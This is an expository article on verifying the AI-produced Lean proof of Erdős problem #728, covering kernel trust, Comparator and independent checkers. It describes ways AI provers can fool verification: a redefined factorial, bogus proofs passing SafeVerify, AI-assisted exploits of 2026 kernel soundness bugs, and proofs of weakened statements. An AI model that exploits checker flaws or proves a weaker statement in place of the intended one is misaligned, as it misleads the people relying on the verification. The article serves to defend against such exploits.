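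This version makes it possible to prove the lemma without mentioning digits. The first two sentences of the sample solution above show that the inequality holds for every j from 1 to J, so the exponent of p is at least J. A literal translation of the English proof would first require proving facts that connect digits with remainders, so it helps to look up the library's version of a theorem before writing the informal proof for Aristotle.

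Mathlib also requires an upper limit on j, which can be any number greater than the logarithm of 2m to base p. The Lean proof must show that the J values lie below this limit, which follows from pʲ ≤ 2 · (m mod pʲ) ≤ 2m.

Sothanaphan cites the Chernoff bound as a standard inequality, but the Lean file contains a proof. The names `lemma_exp_sum_X_p` and `lemma_markov_exp` indicate the usual method, which bounds a sum of exponentials and then applies Markov's inequality.

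There are pᴸ sequences of L digits in base p. Each sequence has weight 1/2ˣ, where x is its number of large digits. If h of the p possible digits are large, the total weight is (p − h/2)ᴸ, because each position contributes p − h digits of weight 1 and h digits of weight 1/2. For p = 3 and L = 2, only the digit 2 is large. Four sequences have weight 1, four have weight 1/2 and one has weight 1/4, for a total of 6.25, or 2.5².

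The expected number of large digits is μ = Lh/p, so the total weight is

pᴸ (1 − h/(2p))ᴸ ≤ pᴸ e^(−μ/2).

Every sequence with at most μ/2 large digits has weight at least 2^(−μ/2), so there are at most pᴸ e^(−μ/2) 2^(μ/2) such sequences. This is about pᴸ e^(−0.153μ), slightly smaller than the bound of pᴸ e^(−μ/8) that the proof needs.

The formula for the total weight relies on each remainder from 0 to pᴸ − 1 corresponding to exactly one sequence of L digits. A proof in English can just say that the digits are uniform, but a Lean proof has to construct the correspondence or prove the formula by induction on L.

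**The existence of a good m.** The English proof of this step says "for large M" or an equivalent several times, each time meaning that an inequality holds for all M beyond some bound M₀. For a fixed number of inequalities, one can take the largest bound. But here there is one inequality for each prime up to 2k, and k grows with M. If each prime had its own M₀, there might be no M that exceeded the bounds for all the primes up to 2k. The proof needs a single M₀ that works for all these primes, which is presumably why the lemma for the threshold inequality is named `lemma_threshold_weak_uniform`.

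The union bound needs similar care. One of its terms is 4kM^0.9, which Sothanaphan describes as "easily" negligible next to M. Since k is about c log M, this requires log M to be much smaller than M^0.1. That is eventually true, but log M is larger for every M from 4 up to about 3 × 10¹⁵. Lean users can apply general theorems about limits instead of calculating where M^0.1 overtakes log M, but they have to do this for each term and combine the results. In the Lean file, `lemma_sum_bad_carries_le_bound` bounds the sum for numbers with too few carries, and `lemma_sum_bad_carries_small` shows that the bound is small.

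The Lean file does not always give a step more space than the English text does. The interval bound, the only substantial step missing from Pomerance's 2015 paper, has no lemma of its own. Aristotle proved it inside `lemma_small_primes_good`, so a reader scanning the lemma names for the new idea would miss it. In Sothanaphan's paper, the bound is Lemma 4, with its own name and proof.

### The way back into English

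By 6 January the forum had a formal proof of #728 but no readable account of it. Sothanaphan worked with ChatGPT to extract one from Alexeev's file and published the conversation. The conversation contains many drafts but not the final text, because he then rewrote substantial parts himself. He checked that the English proof was correct, to the standard he would apply to his own journal submission. This is easier than checking whether the proof matches the Lean file.

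Tao found this ability to write and rewrite an argument more interesting than the solution itself. A readable paper normally takes so much work that authors later change only small parts, such as the proof of one lemma. Reorganizing the whole text takes time and can introduce new errors. Tao expects that people could quickly make their own versions at whatever level of detail they want, using AI to produce the text and proof assistants to check the arguments. He would still like an official paper whose essential parts are mainly the work of people, though he can see a case for leaving routine proofs to AI text and Lean code. In a later post, Tao describes a growing mismatch between how fast mathematicians can now generate proofs and how fast they can verify and digest them.

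The first version of Sothanaphan's paper, dated 10 January, shows a weakness in this plan. Its Theorem 1, like its abstract, sets no condition on the sizes of a and b, so the trivial solutions with a = n and b equal to the gap are enough to prove it. Sothanaphan knew that the problem needed a restriction, since his introduction suggests one, but he seems to have overlooked that the theorem as worded was trivial. By 27 January, he had added the missing condition.

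The condition was missing only from the English statement. The omission did not affect the proof, because its triples always met the condition. Lean could not have caught the omission, since its kernel checks only the Lean file. To check a rewritten text in the way Tao envisages, someone would have to formalize that text again or compare its statements with the Lean ones by hand.

Later versions of the paper also contain results that did not come from the Lean file, such as the refinement with the constant √(log 2). The paper's table of Lean names covers only the original fourteen lemmas.

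## What the Lean check certifies and how to repeat it

The Lean check of #728 covers only one theorem, `erdos_728_fc` in Alexeev's file, so other claims about #728 need other evidence. When Lean accepts the theorem, the kernel has verified that this formal statement follows in Lean's logic from Lean's axioms and the definitions used in the statement and proof.

### How a proof becomes a term

Every expression in Lean has a type; the number 12, for example, has type ℕ. A statement such as "604,800 divides 7,257,600" is also a type, and its terms are its proofs. Proving a theorem therefore means writing a term whose type is the theorem.

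The proof of the small example 7! 5! ∣ 10! 2! was `Dvd.intro 12 h`, where a tactic supplied h. The library function `Dvd.intro` takes a number q and a proof that x · q = y, and returns a proof that x divides y. The kernel checks that h proves 7! 5! · 12 = 10! 2!, and that the result has the type the author declared. With 13 in place of 12, h would have to prove a false equation, so no such h exists.

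Longer statements work the same way. A proof of "for every C > 0" is a function that takes a number C and a proof that C is positive, and returns a proof of the rest. A proof of "there are a, b and n" consists of three numbers and a proof that they satisfy the clauses. The proof of #728 is a function that turns any window into a proof that a suitable triple exists. Nobody can run it to print a triple, because the argument counts the bad values of m to show that a good one exists, but never constructs it.

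Aristotle mostly writes tactics, which build such terms. These two theorems have the same type, and the kernel checks a term in each case:

```lean
theorem by_tactics (x y z : ℕ) (h : x ∣ y) : x ∣ y * z := by
  obtain ⟨q, hq⟩ := h
  exact ⟨q * z, by rw [hq, mul_assoc]⟩

theorem by_term (x y z : ℕ) (h : x ∣ y) : x ∣ y * z :=
  Dvd.dvd.mul_right h z
```

Lean's kernel checks the finished proof term the same way whatever produced it, so the check does not rely on Aristotle, GPT-5.2 Pro or the tactics being correct. A bug in the `rw` tactic, for example, would normally produce a term of the wrong type, which the kernel would reject.

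The formal statement lacks this protection, because the kernel has nothing to compare it with.

### What remains to be trusted

ammkrn's *What is the kernel?* describes Lean's kernel as minimal, but it still has to compute, because two types that look different can be equal once Lean has unfolded the definitions and done the arithmetic. The kernel also generates the induction rule for every new data type.

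Most Lean mathematics uses three axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets users build a new type by treating related objects as equal, which is how Mathlib builds the real numbers from sequences of fractions. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any nonempty type and, together with the other two, implies that every statement is either true or false. The statement of #728 involves real numbers and logarithms, so the list of axioms it depends on should contain all three, however elementary the proof is.

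**The definitions.** The theorem is about factorials, divisibility and logarithms only if `Nat.factorial`, `∣` and `Real.log` mean what their names suggest. In Mathlib the risk is small, because thousands of other theorems use these definitions and many would fail if one were wrong. A bigger risk is that a file quietly replaces them:

```lean
namespace Erdos728

def Nat.factorial (_ : ℕ) : ℕ := 1

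theorem fake : Nat.factorial 8 * Nat.factorial 4 ∣
    Nat.factorial 10 * Nat.factorial 2 := by
  simp [Nat.factorial]

end Erdos728
```

Under the usual definition of the factorial, this theorem is false because the quotient is 7.5. Inside the namespace `Erdos728`, however, `Nat.factorial` refers to the new definition, so the theorem only states that 1 divides 1, and the kernel correctly accepts it. The file contains no `sorry` and no added axiom, and a reader who looks only at the theorem won't notice the changed definition. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns about the same trick with Fermat's Last Theorem.

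The Lean check depends on the compiled file being built from the source that people read, and on the computer running Lean correctly. Because Mathlib takes hours to build, most users also download a compiled copy and trust that nobody has altered it.

**The human reading of the statement.** The tests for a formal statement given earlier apply here, and no checker can replace them.

### Rechecking the file

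How much checking a proof needs depends on whether its author could be trying to deceive. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* calls a proof attempt honest if it may contain mistakes but does not try to get around the system. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious" and recommends stronger tools for them. An AI prover can belong in this category without intending harm, because a system that searches for anything the checker will accept may find a flaw in the checker.

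The procedure below is for a reader who is willing to run the file on their own computer. It uses these commands:

```
lake exe cache get
lake build +ErdosProblems.Erdos728b
grep -nE "sorry|axiom|native_decide|unsafe|implemented_by|extern|skipKernelTC|addDecl|elab|macro|notation|instance" path/to/Erdos728b.lean
lake env lean4checker --fresh ErdosProblems.Erdos728b
```

It also uses a short Lean file that the reader writes:

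```lean
import Mathlib
import ErdosProblems.Erdos728b
open Filter Topology

theorem my_copy :
    ∀ᶠ ε : ℝ in 𝓝[>] 0, ∀ C > (0 : ℝ), ∀ C' > C,
      ∃ a b n : ℕ, 0 < n ∧ ε * n < a ∧ ε * n < b ∧
        Nat.factorial a * Nat.factorial b ∣
          Nat.factorial n * Nat.factorial (a + b - n) ∧
        a + b > n + C * Real.log n ∧
        a + b < n + C' * Real.log n :=
  erdos_728_fc.mp trivial

#print axioms erdos_728_fc
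```

The module name `ErdosProblems.Erdos728b` is correct only if the folder containing `ErdosProblems` is the root of the Lean source. If the theorem is inside a namespace, its name needs the namespace as a prefix.

1. **Obtain the file.** `Erdos728b.lean` is in the folder `src/v4.24.0/ErdosProblems` of Alexeev's repository `lean-proofs`. Write down the identifier of the exact revision. This guards against checking the wrong proof, such as the partial one of 4 January or a later edit.

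2. **Use the stated versions.** The folder name points to Lean 4.24.0, and the project's own settings should fix the revision of Mathlib. According to the Lean community's page, a loose Lean file is not enough, because Lean has a new release every month and Mathlib typically changes many times a day. The wrong version usually causes a false alarm, in which a correct proof fails because a lemma has a new name. More rarely, a definition has changed and the theorem has changed with it.

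3. **Compile.** The first command downloads the compiled Mathlib and the second builds the file. Errors here reveal broken steps and unfinished goals. Naming the module matters, because a plain `lake build` normally compiles only what the project's root file imports. It can succeed without touching the proof at all.

4. **Search the text.** The `grep` command finds `sorry`, new axioms and commands that change how Lean reads or checks a file. A match may be harmless, for instance a word in a comment. The search does not cover other files that this one imports, so repeat it for any that are not part of Mathlib. It also misses the fake factorial above, which needs only an ordinary `def`, so look through the definitions as well.

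5. **Print the axioms.** The last line of the Lean file should list only `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. The name `sorryAx` means that the theorem depends on a missing proof somewhere, perhaps in another file. This step is necessary because Lean's editor can show its blue check marks next to a theorem that relies on an unproved lemma. In Lean 4.24.0, `Lean.trustCompiler` in the list means that part of the proof is a calculation that Lean ran as compiled code and the kernel took on trust.

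6. **Compare the statement.** The reader should take `my_copy` from Google DeepMind's collection or write it from scratch, but not copy it from the file under test. The term `erdos_728_fc.mp trivial` removes the prefix `True ↔`. If the file has dropped the prefix, `erdos_728_fc` alone will do. A wrong quantifier, a missing clause or a replaced factorial makes Lean report a type mismatch.

7. **Replay the proof.** The program lean4checker reads the stored proofs and sends them through the kernel again. With `--fresh` it includes everything the file imports. This catches code that adds a theorem to Lean's records without showing it to the kernel, as well as honest bugs in how Lean keeps those records. It uses the same kernel, though, so a second opinion on the kernel itself requires a different program.

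Step 5 also has a weakness. In May 2025 Jason Rute argued in the Lean community's chat that a serious checker should not rely on `#print axioms`, because that command is user-interface code and may have bugs. According to the Lean Language Reference, before a fix released in September 2025, Lean failed to collect axioms that other axioms mention, so the list could omit `Lean.trustCompiler`. Lean 4.24.0 includes the fix.

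This order is unsafe for a reader who distrusts the file, because compiling a Lean file can run arbitrary code. By step 3, a hostile author's code could already have altered the reader's copy of the statement or the checker.

### Comparator

Comparator is a program that the Lean developers wrote for such cases. Reservoir's *Comparator*, a page in Lean's package index, gives the procedure. The judge writes a file, `Challenge.lean`, with the theorem and `sorry` in place of a proof. The other party supplies `Solution.lean`, with the same theorem and a real proof. For #728 the settings would be:

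```json
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["erdos_728_fc"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
  "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

Comparator builds each file in a sandbox, which limits what the code can change, and exports the results in a simple format. It then checks that every definition used in the challenge's statement is the same in the solution, checks that the solution uses only permitted axioms, and replays the whole solution through the kernel. The last setting adds nanoda, a second kernel.

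The main advantage over step 6 is that the two files are built separately, so Comparator reads the challenge before the solution can affect it. In the reader's Lean file, `my_copy` comes after the import of `Erdos728b`, and an imported file can change notation. If a malicious file redefined the symbol `∣`, `my_copy` would be wrong in the same way as the theorem it was supposed to test.

Other comparison tools have been easier to fool. SafeVerify also compares a solution with a trusted statement, but it reads Lean's compiled files and, according to its Reservoir page, does not check for keywords such as `implemented_by` and `extern`. In early January 2026, while the forum was discussing #728, James E Hanson and others in the Lean chat examined a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that SafeVerify had accepted. Comparator avoids loading compiled files directly because corrupted data in them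 can compromise the program that reads them.

Comparator is less convenient. The judge must not have compiled the solution beforehand, and the sandbox needs Linux. Rute, who tried it in December 2025, found the sandbox requirement burdensome. He also thought the rule against compiling first protected only against very sophisticated attacks, beyond the ability of the AI systems of the time and almost all Lean users. His view was reasonable then, but AI systems found several ways to attack the kernel the following summer.

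Comparator cannot check an answer that the challenge leaves open, such as `answer(sorry)` in the older format of Google DeepMind's collection, so a person still has to check that answer. For #728, it is simpler to put `True ↔` in the challenge or leave it out of both files.

On Lean's evaluation site, a public benchmark of hard formalization problems, a problem counts as solved if and only if comparator accepts the solution, according to Reservoir's *Lean Eval*. People write and review the problem statements, but nobody has to read the proofs.

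A formalization concerning Erdős's unit distance conjecture is a good model for the #728 formalization. Reservoir's *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* prints the three standard axioms, gives the build commands and points to a separate repository with a challenge file that imports only Mathlib. A sceptical reader needs to study only that short file. Claude, Aristotle and OpenAI's Codex produced the formalization in one working day in June 2026.

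### Independent checkers

A second kernel is useful if other people wrote it, because they are less likely to have made the same mistakes. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented the first complete alternative to the official C++ kernel. It is written in Lean, can check all of Mathlib, and runs 20% to 50% slower than the original. Carneiro has also proved parts of it correct. The other established checker, nanoda, is written in Rust.

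Lean now comes with both, and with two more kernels that have been formally verified, con-leche and con-ron. The Lean Language Reference recommends running comparator with the option `--paranoid`, which uses several kernels at once. Only recent versions of Lean have this option. For a file written for 4.24.0, one can install the separate comparator program with a matching export tool, or update the file to a current version. Updating may change the proof, which is harmless if the statement stays the same.

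The *Lean Kernel Arena*, Lean's public test of proof checkers, listed 36 entries in November 2026, including one in COBOL and one in the typesetting language TeX, though some are variants of the same program. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean each rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the test. Checking Mathlib took the official kernel about 34 minutes of computing time and nanoda 16, so running a second checker adds little computing time.

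### Kernel bugs found in 2026

A soundness bug is an error that lets the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. One such bug is enough to prove anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction. The Lean developers fixed several in the summer of 2026 and described them in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) and *Lean 4.33.1* (2026). The table shows the main ones.

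| Fixed in | Error | Repair | What stops the false proof without the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | The kernel allowed undeclared variables in some definitions | Reject them | Comparator |
| 4.32.2, 28 July | Some arguments in nested data types escaped type checking | Check them | A current version of nanoda |
| 4.33.0, 10 August | The kernel failed to recognize some types as statements | Recognize them | A second kernel such as nanoda |
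| 4.33.1, 21 August | Answers about equality depended on earlier questions | Store each answer separately | nanoda |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | The kernel mistook some malformed terms for ordinary data | Reject them | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | A counter in Lean's memory management could overflow | Stop it from wrapping round | Kernels that do not use Lean's runtime |

The bug fixed on 28 July attracted the most attention. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes much of the developers' account. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which concerns repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number x by 3x + 1. Kumar had produced it with AI assistance, and it contained no `sorry`. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers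 had a fix within an hour.

The false disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which had a different bug. Nanoda checked the arguments that the official kernel skipped, but the proof placed an expression that exploited nanoda's bug where the official kernel did not check. Someone had independently reported the nanoda bug, and its developer had already fixed it. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Two checkers therefore give less protection than one might expect against a prover that can search for weaknesses in both, especially if the checkers are out of date.

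The fourth bug in the table is more subtle, because the answers it affected were mathematically correct. The kernel's equality test never accepts unequal expressions, but it sometimes rejects equal ones. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal. After confirming that A equals B and B equals C, it would accept that A equals C, even if a direct comparison would have failed. Other parts of the kernel relied on getting the same answer every time, so a carefully built input could turn the inconsistency into a contradiction. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the problem using the company's internal models. Selsam also reported the last two bugs in the table.

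The release described in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) adds further safety checks to the kernel and fixes an error outside it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying check marks beside a nonsensical proof because of a bug in a function that cuts up strings.

Lean 4.24.0 is older than all these repairs, and the Collatz bug affects every Lean 4 version up to 4.31.0, according to a security notice from Openwall (2026). This is no reason to doubt the #728 proof. Only code that sends a specially built data type straight to the kernel can trigger the Collatz bug, because Lean's normal front end catches the error. Selsam's three bugs also require deliberately constructed input. A proof about factorials and digits doesn't need such code, and the search in step 4 would show whether the file contains any.

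Evidence from outside Lean also supports the proof. Sothanaphan extracted a complete argument from Alexeev's file and checked it by hand, which would have been impossible if the proof had relied on a bug, because there would have been no valid argument to extract. Pomerance's note proves a stronger result by a closely related method. A replay with current checkers would still be worth doing because it takes little effort, but the truth of the theorem does not depend on it.

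### Which claims rest on the check

Public discussion of #728 often combines five claims in one sentence, but the Lean check supports only the first. The last column gives the kind of evidence that would count most against each claim.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What could overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem is true | The kernel's acceptance of `erdos_728_fc`, with Sothanaphan's hand check and Pomerance's proof as further support | A contradiction in Lean's logic, or an exploited kernel bug together with errors in both written proofs |
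| It is Erdős's question | The wording and context of the 1975 passage, and the forum's agreement on a reading | A letter or later paper in which Erdős or a coauthor explains the question differently |
| It is new | KoishiChan's unsuccessful literature search, and no earlier solution since | An older paper that proves the result for every C |
| AI found it unaided | Barreto's account of his prompts, which Tao accepted | A record of the prompts that contains a mathematical hint |
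| The English writeup matches the Lean proof | Sothanaphan's list of corresponding lemmas | A line-by-line comparison that finds a lemma with a different statement or proof |

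## When a checked proof answers a different question

On 30 November 2025, five weeks before Barreto announced the first proof of #728, news spread that Aristotle had solved Erdős problem #124 by itself. The Lean proof was correct, and it answered the question on the Erdős Problems website. Within hours, Thomas Bloom pointed out that Erdős had also asked a harder question, which the proof did not appear to address.

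### The two versions of problem #124

Both versions concern sums of powers of several different bases. The bases are all at least 3, and the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of the bases, using each power of each base at most once. For example, with bases 3, 4 and 7, 40 is 3³ + 3² + 4¹.

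The website's version of the problem allows d⁰ = 1 as a power, but the original version in *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers* (Burr, Erdős and colleagues, 1996) does not. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* now has a separate theorem for each version, one with powers starting at d⁰ and one with powers starting at dᵏ for any k ≥ 1. It credits Alexeev and Aristotle with solving the d⁰ version.

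With the 1s available, the proof takes a paragraph. List all the powers in increasing order, which for 3, 4 and 7 gives 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. Let t be the next number to be listed, let S be the sum of the numbers already listed, and for each base d let dᵉ be its first power not yet on the list. The earlier powers of d add up to (dᵉ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (t − 1)/(d − 1) because dᵉ is at least t. Summing over all the bases shows that S is at least t − 1, so t is at most S + 1. If the earlier numbers produce every total from 0 to S, then including t produces every total up to S + t, so the totals never leave a gap.

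This argument fails without the 1s. For 3, 4 and 7, no sum equals 1 or 2, and the same calculation guarantees only t − 4 instead of t − 1. The harder version also requires that the bases have no common factor. The bases 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 satisfy the condition on the fractions, but if the powers start at d¹, every sum is even.

The website's wording covers only sufficiently large numbers, although the short proof works for every whole number. This is a small clue that something was missing, because the restriction makes sense in the harder version, where 1 can never be obtained.

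### How mathematicians scaled back the claim

Nguyễn (2025) posted the news in the Lean community's chat, in the thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, and asked whether it was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a prominent advocate of Lean, replied within an hour. He wanted someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm the statement before everyone got excited, and someone to check the literature. He also remarked that the solution was very short.

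Buzzard had also noticed talk of a fault in Google DeepMind's Lean statement. Firsching and colleagues report that the statement did contain an unintended extra hypothesis, but that Aristotle's proof did not use it, so the fault was harmless.

Bloom answered about three hours after the first message. He accepted that the proof correctly solved a problem Erdős had asked in at least one source, and judged the problem to be at the level of a mathematical competition. Erdős had posed the easier version by itself in two fairly obscure problem collections from 1997. Bloom had never tried to solve it and doubted that anyone had thought about it seriously. He also suspected that it might have appeared in a competition, and therefore in Aristotle's training data.

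It is uncertain whether Erdős meant to ask the easier version. Bloom speculated that he had the 1996 question in mind and miswrote it a year later. But Bloom also noted that the 1996 paper does not mention the easy solution, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. The phrase "sufficiently large" suggests a mistake, though Erdős could have copied it from the earlier paper without considering whether the new version needed it.

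Barreto's first theorem on #728 was in much the same position as the proof of #124. But forum participants settled how to interpret #728 before the second proof existed, whereas for #124 the comparison with the original paper came after the announcement.

The fault in #124 was also harder to see than the one in #728. Anyone who tries a = b = n in the website's version of #728 can tell that Erdős did not mean to ask that question. The easier version of #124 is a sensible question with a neat proof, so a reader would have to open the 1996 paper to find out that a harder version exists.

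### How often statements miss their source

Three measurements from 2026 give some idea of how common such mismatches are. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report one in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Firsching and colleagues report another in an audit, and Igor Rivin (igorrivin, 2026) reports the third in *From 67% to 97%*.

| What the test covered | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
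| Answers in prose by Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent | 200 answers to Erdős problems marked open | 137 wrong, 50 correct for an unintended reading, 13 correct for the intended question |
| Lean statements in Formal Conjectures | 100 statements, none marked open | At least 14 unfaithful to their source |
| Lean statements and proofs by Aristotle | 823 textbook problems | 97.6% with a complete proof, 67.3% with a correct statement |

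Feng and colleagues, including Barreto, ran Aletheia in December 2025 on the 700 problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. Aletheia's checking step passed 212 answers, and mathematicians could grade 200 of them as right or wrong. The study did not use Lean, so it measures how often a solver answers the wrong question, regardless of the language the answer is in.

Of the 63 correct answers, 50 (79%) addressed a question Erdős had not meant to ask. Much of this is due to selection, because an accidental reading is often far easier than the intended one and a solver therefore succeeds with it more often. Of all 700 problems, about 7% produced a correct answer to an unintended question and about 2% a correct answer to the intended one. The same selection affects Lean proofs of open problems. Even if few formal statements are faulty, the faulty ones will be over-represented among those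 that an AI system proves.

Most of the 50 had an avoidable cause. Aletheia had not received the definitions on Bloom's website, so it sometimes used another valid meaning of a technical term. Others came from errors in the website's text or in Erdős's own papers.

Erdős misstated Problem #75 in a 1995 paper, and the website copied his wording accurately. He had stated it correctly in a 1982 paper and in another from 1995. The misstated version asks whether a graph can need uncountably many colours to give neighbouring vertices different ones, even though every large finite part of it contains many vertices with no edges between them. Aletheia correctly derived the answer yes from a theorem published in 2020, but outside experts then told the team that this was not the intended question. For a stronger form of the question, Feng and colleagues give the missing condition, which limits the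 size of the whole graph to ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity.

The Formal Conjectures audit covered 100 statements that people had already reviewed. Half were research results, and the rest were tests, textbook facts and supporting lemmas, which are usually easier to state. The rate for research problems may therefore be higher than 14%.

The kind of error matters as much as how often errors occur. Of the 14 unfaithful statements, seven differed slightly from the source but were at least as hard, four were impossible to prove, and three were too weak. If only a proof counts as success, only the three weak statements can produce a false success. For an open yes-or-no question, the four unprovable statements can also produce one, because a solver may disprove a statement and appear to have settled the question.

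Rivin took the problems from Pólya and Szegő's *Problems and Theorems in Analysis*, a 1925 collection, and had Aristotle write both the statement and the proof. The two percentages imply that at least 30% of the problems got a complete proof of a faulty statement. One problem is to prove that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, placed on either pan of a balance, can weigh any whole number of units in exactly one way. Aristotle proved that a way exists but left out the claim that there is only one.

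Rivin's two other examples are less worrying because a reader who looks for the main theorem will notice at once that it's missing. In both, Aristotle proved some auxiliary lemmas but never stated the theorem, and in one the code broke off partway. The 67.3% therefore includes both unfinished and misleading work, and separate figures would be useful.

There are other reasons to treat the 67.3% figure with care. Rivin offers a competing service, for which the same post reports 97.4%. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, decided which statements were correct in a smaller companion test, *Polya-Szego Lean 4 Formalization Benchmark* (2026), and a model probably did the same in the larger one. An earlier report by Rivin put Aristotle's success at formalization at about 99%, apparently by counting proofs that compiled, so the rate depends heavily on what one counts.

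None of this gives a probability that the statement of #728 is wrong. Aristotle most likely did not write that statement, and many people have examined it since.

### Warning signs and safeguards

Buzzard argued from the length of the proof, saying that most interesting problems are unlikely to have very short solutions. He cited a theorem of logic that, for any number N, some provable statement has no proof shorter than N times its own length. James E Hanson objected in the same thread that this theorem concerns artificial statements, and that nobody can rule out a three-page elementary proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

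Hanson is right about the logic, but a short proof is still a good reason to reread the statement. Joseph Myers, another participant, listed some possible explanations for a short proof: the solution may already be in the literature, the problem may follow almost immediately from a known result, nobody may have spent time on it, or the literal statement may be easier than the intended one. Innocent explanations are common among obscure Erdős problems, but a very short proof of a famous conjecture would be much more suspicious.

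A proof that does not use part of the statement is also worth a second look. Aristotle's proof of #124 did not need one hypothesis, and the easy argument makes the words "sufficiently large" unnecessary. Hypotheses are usually there for a reason, so an unused one may mean that the problem as stated is not the one its author intended, though sometimes it only means that the theorem is stronger than the author expected.

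Alexeev used Aristotle to complete a Lean formalization for problem #367, but wrote the final statement himself "to guard against AI exploits", according to Tao's account, quoted in Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*. The whole formalization took two to three hours. Statements written by hand can still contain human mistakes, and Firsching and colleagues note that people wrote all the early statements in Formal Conjectures by hand.

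Another safeguard is to make the prover derive known facts first. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, used it with AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that combines a language model with AlphaProof. They had Gemini translate 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences into Lean. Before attempting a conjecture, the system had to prove that the Lean definition of the sequence gave the first few terms listed in the encyclopedia. It went on to prove 44 conjectures that human reviewers judged to be new and correctly stated. However, this check tests only the definition of the sequence, so it would miss a wrong quantifier in the conjecture itself.

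Tsoukalas and colleagues also ran the system on 353 Lean statements of open Erdős problems. After each success, experts compared the Lean statement with the original problem. Two of the problems depended on the meaning of "density". A set has no ordinary density if its share of the whole numbers up to x never settles on one value as x grows. It still has an upper and a lower density, which are roughly the highest and lowest values to which the share keeps returning.

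Problem #741 concerns sets A for which A + A, the set of all sums of two members of A, has positive density. The first part asks whether A can always be divided into two sets A₁ and A₂ so that A₁ + A₁ and A₂ + A₂ also have positive density. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that the system proved the answer is no for ordinary density and yes for upper density, while the question for lower density remains open. A reviewer could understand every symbol in the Lean statement and still not know which of the three densities Erdős meant.

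A living author can clarify what they meant by a problem. AlphaProof Nexus solved a version of problem 57 from Ben Green's list of open problems, with certain functions taking real values. Green told the team that he had meant complex values. The team then found a candidate counterexample numerically, and the system proved that this candidate refutes the intended conjecture.

### How Bloom and Epoch AI vetted 68 statements

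FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch AI's benchmark of open Erdős problems, applies most of these safeguards before proof attempts begin. Bloom chose the problems in August 2026 from those then open on his website. He looked for the most difficult and interesting ones, and required that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. He also avoided pairs in which solving one problem would immediately solve the other.

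When a problem contained several possible questions, Bloom picked the one he thought best captured its "spirit", which was usually the hardest. This choice matters a lot for Problem #138, which concerns the van der Waerden number W(k), the smallest N such that any colouring of the numbers from 1 to N with two colours gives k equally spaced numbers the same colour. AlphaProof Nexus had proved a variant that Erdős also posed, that the difference W(k + 1) − W(k) tends to infinity. The benchmark question is whether the k-th root of W(k) tends to infinity, which would mean that W(k) grows faster than any exponential function. This is a much stronger condition. The sequence k², for example, has differences that tend to infinity, but its k-th root tends to 1.

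The benchmark has 68 Lean statements for 65 problems. Formal Conjectures already covered 48 of the problems, and where it had several statements of one problem, Bloom selected the most representative. One of the 48, the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, needed rewriting. It asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that points at distance 1 always differ, and mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7. Since a solver must prove or disprove a fixed statement, Epoch AI replaced the question with three conjectures, one for each number. Bloom also checked the machine translations of the other 17 problems against the originals. Epoch AI runs every submission through Comparator.

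This procedure is strong, mainly because the reviewer has spent years comparing the sources. It may be weaker for the statements that people had already written. Adamczewski and Bloom describe checking each machine translation, but for the statements from Formal Conjectures they describe only choosing between alternatives. If the audit's rate of 14% applied to those 50 statements, about seven would be unfaithful. The true number is probably lower, because many people have read these prominent problems closely. An unfaithful statement would still matter whether it was proved or disproved, because the benchmark rewards both.

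### When a statement is easy to check

A common argument for trusting Lean proofs is that people need to check only the statement, which is far easier than checking the proof. For some problems this is plainly true. One of the 68 in the benchmark is Graham's question whether infinitely many of the binomial coefficients (2n choose n) share no prime factor with 105. In Lean it fits on one line:

```lean
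theorem graham : {n : ℕ | (Nat.choose (2 * n) n).Coprime 105}.Infinite := by
  sorry
```

Anyone who knows these few Mathlib terms can check it in a minute. The question has no unspecified constants and only one quantifier, and nobody disputes what it means. Textbook exercises are similar. A reader can find the missing half just by comparing Aristotle's theorem about the weights with the printed problem.

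The argument is weaker when the informal question is itself in doubt. A reviewer then has to decide both whether the Lean matches the English and whether the English matches what the author wanted to know. The second task can require old papers, specialists or the author, even when the statement is short. The doubtful detail took up only a few characters in each of these problems: the size of a constant in #728, the first allowed power in #124, the meaning of "density" in #741 and the size of an infinite graph in #75.

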